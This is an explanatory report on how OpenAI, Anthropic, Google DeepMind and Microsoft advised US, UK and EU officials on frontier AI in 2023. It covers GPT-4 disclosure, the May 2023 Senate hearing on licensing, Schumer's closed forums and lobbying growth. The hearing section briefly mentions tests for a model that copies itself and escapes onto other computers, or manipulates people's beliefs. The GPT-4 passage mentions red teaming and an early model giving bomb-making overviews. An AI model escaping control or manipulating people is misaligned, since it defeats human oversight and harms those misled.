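# Frontier AI companies as governments' technical advisers in 2023

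## What governments needed to know in 2023, and who knew it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and code, answer questions and do many other tasks without a separate program for each. The phrase became a policy category in 2023, and four companies built or financed most of the models that officials meant by it. OpenAI, in San Francisco, made ChatGPT and the GPT series of models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, made Claude. Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging its two main AI laboratories. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power.

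Governments in Washington, London and Brussels spent 2023 deciding what, if anything, to do about frontier AI, and they took much of their technical advice from the companies that sold it. The companies may have been the default advisers to some governments, as people often say, but that description may be too strong for others.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, on March 14, 2023. Official attention came quickly after that.

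- **The White House.** On May 4 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. On July 21 seven companies announced voluntary commitments, which are public promises to a government that carry no legal penalty.
- **The US Senate.** On May 16 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a subcommittee and recommended licensing, a rule that a developer needs government permission to train or release certain models. In September Senator Chuck Schumer opened a series of closed forums on AI.
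- **The UK government.** On May 24 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His government then began to hire researchers of its own.
- **The EU AI Act.** On June 14 the European Parliament adopted its position on a law that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, well before ChatGPT.
- **Company safety policies.** On September 19 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. A policy of this kind sets out a developer's own rules, which tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities.

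The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Independent experts were also trying to be heard during these months. An independent expert here means someone who understands frontier models, doesn't work for a company that builds them, and doesn't get most of their funding from such a company.

### What only the developers knew

An official who wanted to write a rule for GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 needed to know how much computation went into training it, what text it learned from, what it would do for a user before OpenAI trained it to refuse, and what the next model would be able to do. OpenAI could answer most of these questions, and hardly anyone else could. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows things that the other needs and cannot check.

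OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the standard example. It reports that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%, and it lists scores on dozens of other exams and benchmarks. But OpenAI withheld further details of the model's architecture (including its size), hardware, training computation, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models."

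The safety reason has some force. The same document reproduces a request for help with making a dangerous chemical at home, and OpenAI reasonably blacked out the answer that an early version of GPT-4 gave. It is harder to see why safety should require withholding the amount of computation used to train the model. One can argue that publishing training details would help rivals build powerful models sooner, but that argument is hard to distinguish from the commercial one.

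The amount of computation used in training matters because it predicts performance well. OpenAI fitted a curve to the results of much smaller models and used it to forecast GPT-4's performance. The curve has the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the model's error in predicting the next word, C is the computation spent on training, and c is the error that no extra computation removes. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final error from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its computation. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most one thousandth of the computation. A developer could therefore know something about a model's abilities before the model was finished. OpenAI published the curve but rescaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1, so readers cannot tell from it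 how much computation was used.

This was awkward for anyone considering a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. A threshold is one of the simpler rules a government can write, but officials need actual training compute figures to set it sensibly and to tell which models exceed it.

Outside researchers had to guess how much text GPT-4 was trained on. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), which appeared in the same month as GPT-4, offers two estimates. Under the scaling laws published by then, a model of the size the paper inferred would have needed about 28 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of training text. If GPT-4 was instead a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token, 2 trillion looked more realistic. Choosing between the estimates meant guessing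 at a design detail that OpenAI had not disclosed.

Test results were another gap in what governments knew. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave, so that its makers can find faults before others exploit them. OpenAI did both before launching GPT-4. It brought in more than 50 outside specialists, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, to attack the model. They had pre-deployment access, meaning permission for outsiders to test a model before its release, and some of what they saw never reached the public. An early version of GPT-4 gave an overview of how to build a bomb, which the launched version refused to do. OpenAI published a few such pairs of answers, along with summary figures, such as that GPT-4 was 82% less likely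 than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests. Several of the headline numbers, including a 19-point gain in factual accuracy, came from OpenAI's own internal tests. But the company also released its software for writing and running evaluations, which let outsiders test the finished product.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of industry influence on American AI policy, treat OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 as a case of "information management", their term for selectively sharing, withholding or distorting what policymakers know. They add that AI companies at the time normally released some of the information OpenAI withheld. This seems a fair description of the public record. The episode establishes that OpenAI chose who saw the details, but the technical report was a public document and isn't evidence that the company refused an official who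 asked in private. OpenAI also promised in the report to share more with further third parties, who would advise on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific openness.

The developers' knowledge was also limited. GPT-4 did worse than OpenAI had forecast on the easiest group of programming problems, and the company conceded that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Developers were better informed than professors on questions such as whether a future model might seek power for itself, but their briefings on such questions were still partly conjecture.

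United Nations University reports that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

### What the US government could find out for itself

A government can get around an information asymmetry if it has enough state capacity, meaning the staff, money, equipment and legal powers to understand, test and regulate a technology itself. In 2023 the United States had little of this capacity for frontier AI.

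The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, an annual compilation from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tracks where new AI PhDs from North American universities go to work. In 2011 industry and academia each hired about 41% of them. In 2021 industry hired 65.4% (195 graduates), academia 28.2% (84) and government 0.7% (two).

The figure of two people covers only one year's new graduates, not everyone already on the federal payroll. A government can also hire experienced people later, or employ good engineers who never took a doctorate. Still, the government share had barely changed in five years, so there was no large group of recent recruits to draw on. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed one full-time frontier AI researcher in mid-2023, according to Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. The drift to industry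 has since eased, though too late to help governments in 2023. The industry share reached 70.7% in 2022, according to Stanford HAI, whose *AI Index Report 2026* shows it flat from 2022 to 2024, with academia taking all of the growth in new PhDs.

Pay is part of the explanation. The top salary on the general US federal pay scale was $183,500 in 2023, and an experienced researcher at a frontier company could earn several times that. Agencies have some special hiring powers that let them pay above the scale, but companies could offer shares as well as a salary. Wei and colleagues list better pay for regulators as one remedy for the "revolving door" between government and industry.

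The agency with the most relevant job was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. In January 2023 it published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but it had no power to make a company hand over a model for testing. Wei and colleagues argue that fully funding NIST would build technical capacity in government and reduce its reliance on industry expertise, which implies that the agency lacked the money its role required. One of the experts they interviewed recalled that many companies had sent NIST comments on the framework, so even the government's own technical guidance drew on industry submissions.

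In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote studies of new technologies for members and their committees from 1974 until Congress withdrew its funding in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, later took up some of that work. But when senators wanted to understand large language models in the spring of 2023, they had no permanent office whose main job was to explain new technologies to them.

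### The policy teams

Within the companies, filling this gap was the job of the policy teams. These teams brief officials, answer government consultations, draft proposals and lobby, and some also do research. Their advice is hard to classify because the same person may explain how a model works and, later the same day, argue against a clause in a bill.

Anna Makanju led OpenAI's team, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark led Anthropic's. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was the public face of a legal and government-affairs operation that had existed for decades before ChatGPT. Google DeepMind had its own policy staff, and Kent Walker was president of global affairs at its parent company.

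OpenAI's global affairs team had about three people at the start of 2023 and grew to dozens later. Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation* (2024) reports that the team grew from three people to 35 by June 2024, with a plan for 50 by the end of that year. PYMNTS has the same numbers, but both outlets were repeating one Financial Times story, for which OpenAI supplied the information. The figures therefore come from a single, interested source, though OpenAI had little reason to understate its own reach. David Robinson, the company's head of policy planning, said that when ChatGPT already had 100 million users, senior people would ask for a conversation and "there was nobody who could pick up the phone."

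The figure of three probably leaves out some relevant people. Sandhini Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger, who co-led work on GPT-4's system card (the document that describes a model's risks), were policy researchers, not lobbyists. Comparable counts for the other three companies are hard to find. At Google and Microsoft, one would first have to decide which of the many government-affairs staff were working on AI.

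OpenAI, at least, did not have a large policy team in early 2023. Three people could not brief several governments at once, which may partly explain why so much of the recorded contact from that spring involves chief executives. A year later, OpenAI was still spending far less on lobbying than Meta. It spent $340,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2024, which Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024) describes as a 30% expansion. Meta spent $7.6 million in the same three months, according to Computing.

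For the industry as a whole, Wei and colleagues cite a count by Cheng and Tanglis showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and that industry organizations had hired 85% of them. That count covers any company with a stake in AI, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers in particular. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that OpenAI has kept hiring, with three key additions for work on state legislation alone.

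### When advice becomes capture

When a government knows little about a technology and the companies building it know a lot, people soon bring up regulatory capture. The term needs a definition because in 2023 people applied it to nearly any contact between an official and an AI company.

Under Wei and colleagues' test, capture occurs when industry's influence on policymakers results in a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. A bad law that legislators wrote without help from companies is therefore not capture, and neither is a good law that companies lobbied for. The outcome can be a rule that is too weak, a rule that nobody enforces, or the absence of any rule. The study lists 15 mechanisms of influence, including advocacy, which means taking part directly in policymaking through activities such as meetings and hearings, and agenda-setting, which means influencing which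 problems and remedies people discuss rather than which side wins.

Most commentators on AI had something narrower in mind, an idea that goes back to the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. (Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there.) Stigler asked why oil refiners would want import quotas from the state when they could ask for cash. His answer was that cash attracts new firms, which the old firms would have to share it with, so an established industry wants government to keep newcomers out.

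Stigler therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and federal control over deposit insurance, which had cut the rate at which new banks opened by 60%. He also tested whether industries use regulation to hold back rival products, using the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railroads most on short hauls, and states where the average rail haul was short tended to impose tighter limits.

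Stigler's model is weakest when regulation is just beginning, as AI regulation was in 2023. ProMarket (2021), in a reassessment fifty years on, observes that industries have so often opposed new rules that the model has difficulty explaining how regulation begins, and that economists still lack a good theory of it. The model's appeal to people watching the Senate in May 2023 was still understandable, and their suspicion was reasonable, because the head of a leading AI company was asking for licenses, Stigler's favorite example. The broader definition also allows for the opposite worry, held by most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed, that companies would get rules that were too weak, or none.

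So the warning sign depends on the model. On Stigler's account it is a large company that asks for strict and expensive rules, while on the broader account it may be a company that praises regulation in public and works to soften its text in private. The same firm could do both in one year.

Neither model treats giving advice as wrong in itself. Wei and colleagues say some industry participation is inevitable and even desirable, particularly where it gives regulators technical expertise and insight into what companies are doing internally. This is hard to dispute after GPT-4. If only OpenAI knew how much computation the model had used, an official who refused to speak to OpenAI would not have known. But companies tend to mix useful facts with self-interested arguments. A former congressional staffer told the researchers about a hearing at which witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange offered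 real knowledge of cybercrime along with points that suited the company.

The first part of the test requires a view of the public interest, and the experts in the study together named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Someone who cares most about catastrophic accidents and someone who cares most about competition could therefore agree on who lobbied for a licensing law and still disagree about whether it was capture.

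They could also disagree about the remedy. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) broadly shares Stigler's view of the large technology companies. He notes that agencies short of expertise have to turn to the industry they regulate for guidance, and concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to general law, such as the law of fraud and negligence. Wei and colleagues start from the same shortage but want governments to hire, fund and build until they depend less on the companies. Which remedy is better depends largely on whether a government can acquire expertise quickly enough to use it. If it can, dependence on company advice is a temporary problem with a known solution. Otherwise, Dickinson's case for restraint is stronger, though some companies would also be glad to see AI left to general law.

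## The US Senate: the May 2023 hearing and the closed AI forums

Congress took advice from the frontier companies at public hearings and in closed forums that Senate leaders organized. In the best-known hearing, on May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned three witnesses for almost three hours. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The witnesses were OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, IBM chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and had long criticized the methods behind systems like ChatGPT.

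Altman asked Congress for licensing at the May 2023 hearing, but others proposed a new agency before he did, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). People tend to remember the hearing for his request for a licensing agency, which is mostly accurate.

### What each witness proposed

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, got the plainest answers by asking each witness for two or three rules they would make as "queen or king for a day."

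Montgomery gave IBM's standing position, which the company calls precision regulation. Congress would regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the uses most dangerous to people. Companies would have to tell people when they are dealing with a machine and, for high-risk uses, test their systems for bias and other harms. She pointed to the draft EU AI Act, which bans some uses. When Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she didn't think so, because existing regulators had authority in their own fields. Chris Coons of Delaware replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Later she told Cory Booker of New Jersey that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency.

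Mazie Hirono of Hawaii raised a harder problem for IBM's approach. The same model can write a joke or election fraud, so a law that sorts AI by its uses is hard to apply to a product with no fixed use. Montgomery did not really answer this, although Hirono left her little time.

Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines. If a company wants to offer a system to 100 million people, he argued, someone outside the company should examine it first. He also said developers should disclose what their models are trained on, and remarked of GPT-4's training data, "I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not." He asked for independent scientists to get access to models before release, for a monitoring agency with the power to recall products, and for public funding of research on trustworthy AI.

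Altman told Kennedy that he would create an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke licenses when necessary. He would set safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Marcus, one of the industry's best-known critics, made similar proposals. Both wanted an agency, tests before release and outside checks. They differed on what should trigger the rules. Marcus's review depended on how many people would use a system, so it would have applied to OpenAI's existing business, as ChatGPT already had roughly 100 million users. Altman's license depended on a model's capability and would have applied to more powerful future models. Altman also did not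 propose any duty to disclose training data, which OpenAI had just declined to publish for GPT-4.

### The licensing proposal

Altman's written and spoken versions of the proposal differed. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", along with incentives for full compliance. In his spoken opening, he proposed "licensing and testing requirements", which left out registration. A license requirement would let the government refuse permission, while registration would only tell it what a developer was doing.

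The written version has more detail on who would write the rules. "Multi-stakeholder processes", meaning talks among many experts and organizations, would set the standards and update them as the technology changed. Companies would test their models internally and externally before release and publish the results. Governments would have to work out how to apply licensing internationally.

Neither Altman's written statement nor his spoken opening mentions a new American agency. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, raised the subject when he asked Marcus which existing agency could handle AI, and Marcus said the country probably needed a new Cabinet-level organization. Graham then compared AI to nuclear power, which has a commission that licenses plants, and asked Altman whether he agreed that AI tools needed licenses and an agency to oversee them. Altman said OpenAI had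 been calling for licensing and would be "enthusiastic" about an agency. By Kennedy's turn, Altman had put the agency at the top of his list. Peter Welch of Vermont had introduced a House bill for a digital commission the year before. The senators therefore did not get the idea of an agency from OpenAI, though the endorsement of a leading developer surely helped.

Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked where the line would fall. Altman said the easiest rule would be a compute threshold, which would have to change over time, falling as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought harder to define but more accurate. When pressed for examples, he suggested a model that can manipulate people's behavior or beliefs, and one that could help create new biological agents. Both examples were plainly improvised, and he would rather have sent Ossoff's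 office a considered answer. The choice of threshold matters because developers can report their computing power before training starts, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists.

Altman also told Hirono that current models didn't need a licensing scheme. He had in mind later systems approaching artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. The company's offer to accept licensing therefore placed little burden on it in May 2023, because it applied to systems OpenAI hadn't built, under standards nobody had written. The burden could still have become a heavy one, since a working license system would have let officials block OpenAI's most valuable product just when it was ready.

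Altman's licensing proposal may partly fit Stigler's warning that established firms use the state to keep newcomers out. Altman said repeatedly that small companies, open-source projects and independent researchers should stay outside the strictest rules, and that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. A license with that scope would do little to stop someone from starting an AI company, but it could well stop a young company from catching up with the leaders, or stop anyone from releasing a very capable model for free. OpenAI would benefit from either. Altman conceded to Booker that only a few firms would have the resources to train frontier models in any case, and he saw some safety advantage in having fewer to watch.

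Marcus told Welch that one way an agency could fail was regulatory capture, where "we just keep out the little players because we put so much burden" on everyone. Hawley thought this usually happened to agencies and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Altman replied that he had thought people already could, and said clearer consumer protection laws would be good. Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade.

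Altman's emphasis shifted slightly after the hearing. In *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), his written replies dated June 22, he began by telling Kennedy that "a wide range of existing laws already apply to AI", including to OpenAI's products, and that people in medicine, education and employment were already adapting the law in those fields. This is compatible with licensing, but closer to IBM's position than anything he had told Kennedy in person. Fortune's report on the hearing (2023) had described a similar balance among industry leaders, who welcomed some oversight but warned against heavy-handed rules.

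### Altman as the senators' adviser

Several senators already knew Altman. Blumenthal thanked him and Montgomery for meeting with senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do." Booker mentioned an earlier conversation of his own. In a partly joking exchange, Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new agency that would regulate his company. Altman said that he loved his current job, so Kennedy asked if he knew of anyone else, and Altman offered to send names.

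When Ossoff asked what a national privacy law should contain, Altman said that this was "very far out of my area of expertise" and that privacy experts could answer much better. "I'd still like you to weigh in," said Ossoff, and Altman did. Senators also asked him about liability law and warfare, and he claimed no expertise on either. They were deferring to a prominent person more than relying on knowledge that only a developer had. After the hearing, four senators sent written questions to Altman, three to Marcus and two to Montgomery.

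OpenAI's policy staff came up only briefly at the hearing. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about a system for paying musicians that Altman had never heard of, and told him, "You've got your team behind you. Get back to me on that." Altman also promised to send material to Kennedy and Ossoff. The hearing is good evidence of how senators treated a chief executive, and it suggests that his staff would do the follow-up work, but the staff gave their advice to senators' offices rather than at the hearing.

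The senators did not always defer to the witnesses. Blackburn pressed Altman on whether OpenAI had trained a music model on Garth Brooks songs and got no commitment on copyright. Graham asked whether people could sue. Ossoff warned Altman to address the risks to children early or face harsh scrutiny. The senators had their own bills on elections, news publishing and social media, and on those subjects they mostly asked whether the witnesses would support the bills. Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten agencies, but if the agencies lacked scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them."

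Senators and witnesses gave little consideration to the six-month pause in training that an open letter had demanded that spring. Altman said that the letter's framing was wrong and that the important thing was the standards a model had to pass. Blumenthal worried about foreign rivals. Booker said that nobody was going to pause, and Marcus, who had signed the letter, agreed that a pause wasn't realistic. That left a remedy OpenAI favored under discussion, but not the one that would have hurt it most. The senators had their own reasons for rejecting a pause, though, so this is weaker evidence of agenda-setting than it looks.

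The written record is more varied than the list of witnesses. Blumenthal added ten documents to it from eight senders: Stability AI, an AI developer; the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group; two professional associations of engineers and computer scientists; three advocacy groups; and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union. One of the advocacy groups, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, sent a report that takes up more than 1,200 pages of the printed volume. It was much easier for outsiders to get their views printed than to get a senator's attention for seven minutes.

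### What became of licensing

Blumenthal and Hawley kept the idea in the framework for a US AI law that they published on September 8, 2023. An independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensees would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit them.

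The two senators went well beyond what Altman had requested. They gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a license, which contradicts his suggestion that licensing was for later systems. They also wanted developers to disclose information about training data, people to be able to sue over harms (Hawley's idea from May), and the oversight body's staff to be subject to conflict-of-interest rules. OpenAI did not hand Congress a finished design, if that was its hope, but it had some success in making licensing respectable.

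Other companies supported parts of the same agenda. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the subcommittee in July that new and more powerful models needed a testing and auditing regime. In September, Microsoft's Brad Smith backed licensing for advanced models. "Frontier AI Regulation", a paper that company staff wrote with academics that summer, also discussed licensing. But the framework was an outline, and Congress never enacted it.

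Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior government approval like Europe's. Altman said it would be disastrous.

Altman's two positions are hard to reconcile, although the question was a leading one and a person can support licensing while opposing a heavy-handed version of it. In 2023 he had proposed tests that a model "has to pass before it can be deployed", with an agency able to withdraw the developer's license, which is prior approval on any ordinary reading. Perhaps he changed his mind about the risks, or about how well such an agency would work. The politics had also changed, with a new administration that disliked AI regulation and much more talk of competition with China. OpenAI's models had become far more capable too, so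 a threshold that seemed distant in 2023 might have applied to its next release. Altman's testimony does not show which of these explanations is right.

Hawley and Blumenthal, by contrast, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers of the most advanced systems to go through a federal testing program, run by the Department of Energy, before release. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. The company was again supporting binding law, but such rules need not include the licensing it proposed in 2023.

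### Who testified at the later hearings

The May hearing was the first of six that the subcommittee held under the title "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined all six, about 15 hours of testimony, to see how industry's ways of talking about AI affected the senators' understanding of it. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, marked passages of about three lines each, and grouped the passages into themes.

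Leach finds three ideas that company witnesses often expressed and senators took up. The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits, such as cures for cancer. The second is that its development is inevitable, so attempts to slow it are futile. The third, which she calls AI nationalism, is that American companies must stay ahead because their technology carries American values. She argues that together these ideas made light regulation seem natural and drew attention away from present harms, such as discrimination and energy use.

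Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. She says 21 people testified, and her appendix lists 21 names, but elsewhere she counts industry representatives as "ten of sixteen participants." The industry share of the 21 names depends on how one counts people with more than one label.

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled technology industry only | 8 | 38% |
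| Also Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, labeled academia and industry | 10 | 48% |
| Also Margaret Mitchell, labeled AI ethics research and industry | 11 | 52% |
| Also Helen Toner and William Saunders, labeled formerly industry | 13 | 62% |
| Employed at the time by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft | 3 | 14% |

The count of ten industry witnesses is easy to reproduce if Marcus and Bengio count as industry, but the total of sixteen witnesses isn't. The closest match is the first five hearings, which had 17 witnesses, ten of them labelled as industry, so the sentence may date from before Leach added the sixth hearing and be off by one. On the full list, industry witnesses are between a large minority and a modest majority. It seems odd to call Marcus an industry representative at a hearing where he accused the big technology companies of asking for blind trust. The three witnesses from frontier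 developers were Altman, Amodei and Smith, who each testified at a different hearing.

Leach quotes real and recognizable habits of speech, and the May transcript contains many more. Her claim that the ideas passed from companies to senators is weaker. She presents Durbin's remarks on AI's "enormous" potential as an example of senators accepting the industry's view, but he made them in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken. She also quotes an Nvidia executive on the AI genie being out of the bottle and then Booker using the same image, but Booker used it in May, before the executive did in September. Senators may have absorbed these ideas earlier, in private meetings or from the press, but the hearings can't show that they did.

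Leach also reads Altman selectively in one place. She quotes him telling Ossoff that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, and treats this as part of a case for "unfettered AI development." A few sentences later in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he proposes drawing a line at systems that need to be licensed "in a very intense way." Leach gives no counts of how often each theme appeared or who voiced it, and she does not discuss the study's limits. Her three ideas are best read as a careful interpretation of the hearings, since a measurement would require a count and a second reader.

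### Schumer's closed forums

While the subcommittee worked in public, Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate majority leader, organized nine AI Insight Forums between September 13 and December 6, 2023, and led them with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. Schumer argued that ordinary hearings were too slow and too theatrical for AI. The forums were closed to the press and the public, and senators mostly listened. Hawley refused to attend the opening session, complaining that the Senate was inviting monopolists to advise it on how to make money.

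Press reports counted 14 chief executives among the 22 guests at the first closed forum. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Bill Gates, Altman, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Schumer asked everyone whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and by his account every hand went up.

Not all of the 14 chief executives among the 22 attendees represented frontier AI developers. Charles Rivkin ran the Motion Picture Association, whose members worry about AI companies using their films, and Janet Murguía was president and chief executive of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organization. The attendees also included at least three labor leaders: Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild of America West. Maya Wiley represented a coalition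 of civil rights groups, and Deborah Raji was a researcher from the University of California, Berkeley. Big companies still had most of the famous names and probably most of the seats.

The later forums each focused on one theme and received far less publicity. The eighth, on December 6, covered extreme risks, the subject on which senators would seem most likely to depend on the companies. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit news site that tracked the forums, listed 17 guests. Seven came from companies and investment firms, five from universities, four from nonprofits and think tanks, and one, Amanda Ballantyne, from the AFL-CIO.

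Only two of the 17 guests worked for frontier developers: Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Mądry, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for dangerous capabilities. Both were scientists rather than lobbyists. The other business guests included the investor Andrew Ng, who thought fears of catastrophe were overblown, and the head of the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent academics warning about advanced AI, also attended, as did Malo Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had argued for two decades that such systems could kill everyone.

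Some of these labels are debatable. Ng had long taught at Stanford, for example, and one of the five academics worked at a policy center at Georgetown. Reclassifying two or three people would not change the main finding that the Senate heard from more independent experts than people from frontier companies on extreme risks. The opening forum and the eighth were very different, so a claim about "the Insight Forums" based only on the opening one is unreliable.

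Head counts are still a crude measure, because they leave out how long each person spoke, whom the senators believed, and who had briefed their staff beforehand. They also leave out the size of the audience, which was unusually large at the forum with the heaviest corporate presence, where more than 60 senators came to hear Musk and Zuckerberg.

Not much legislation followed. In May 2024 Schumer and his three colleagues published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defense AI research and left the Senate's committees to write the rules. It recommended better testing methods for the most capable models and further work on when the government should require evaluations before release, but it did not propose a licensing agency. The Congress that had held the hearings and forums ended in January 2025 without passing a general AI law. The most notable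 statute since then, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It had little to do with what Altman had asked for or what the forum guests had debated.

This outcome left the companies free to release what they liked, so they could have accepted it, but that doesn't show they caused it. Congress had also failed for years to pass a privacy law, and Coons complained in May that it had failed even though industry was asking for one.

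### The growth in lobbying

Hearings and forums were a small part of the contact between industry and Congress. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counts the rest as far as public filings allow. Wei and colleagues cite its figures of a 120% rise in AI lobbyists and an 85% share for business.

Public Citizen searched the House of Representatives' lobbying filings from 2019 to 2023 for words related to AI, including self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. The number of organizations lobbying on these subjects stayed fairly steady through 2022, when it was 272, then jumped to 566 in 2023. The number of lobbyists rose from 1,552 to 3,410, counting each person once per client. The 2023 total included 2,136 different people.

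The Senate appears in the filings of 3,314 of the 3,410 pairs. Outside Congress, the White House drew the most lobbyists. Their number rose from 323 in the first quarter to 931 in the fourth, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI.

Most of the clients were not frontier companies. The technology industry as a whole supplied about 20% of the lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 81, followed by Intuit, which makes tax software, with 64 and Microsoft with 60, under 2% of the total. Microsoft was the only one of the four frontier companies in the top ten, which also included General Motors and Verizon. A bank that wants to use AI for lending decisions or a carmaker with a self-driving program has strong views about regulation but can give senators little technical advice about GPT-4.

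The filings also make the jump in 2023 hard to interpret, because a lobbyist counts if a client's disclosure mentions AI at all, whether it took up an afternoon or the whole year. After ChatGPT, clients had a reason to attach the term to work they were already doing, which may explain some of the increase. But a doubling in the number of clients is too large to dismiss as relabeling. Public Citizen has good evidence that business interest in AI policy grew very quickly and that business far outnumbered everyone else. Its figures don't show what the lobbyists asked for, and the clients did not all want the same thing. Hollywood studios and AI developers, for instance, were on opposite sides of the copyright question that Blackburn had put to Altman.

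## The White House: from a meeting of four chief executives to voluntary commitments

On May 4, 2023, twelve days before Altman testified in the Senate, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four companies at the White House: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. In its account of the meeting, the White House (2023) described the four companies as "at the forefront of AI innovation" and listed nine officials who joined Harris: Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, chief of staff Jeff Zients and his deputy Bruce Reed, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan, domestic policy adviser Susan Rice, economic adviser Lael Brainard, senior adviser Mike Donilon, White House counsel Stuart Delery, and Arati Prabhakar, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

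This was a very senior group, and only Prabhakar ran an office devoted to science. The list of participants includes no independent expert and no one from Amazon or Meta, which both signed the commitments in July.

President Biden joined the meeting briefly and, according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*, told the executives, "I hope you can educate us as to what you think is most needed." Such remarks are a common courtesy from a host, and officials also told the companies to make sure that products were safe before release. They referred the companies to NIST's risk framework and to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the administration had published in 2022. The discussion covered transparency, ways to evaluate AI systems, and protection against attackers.

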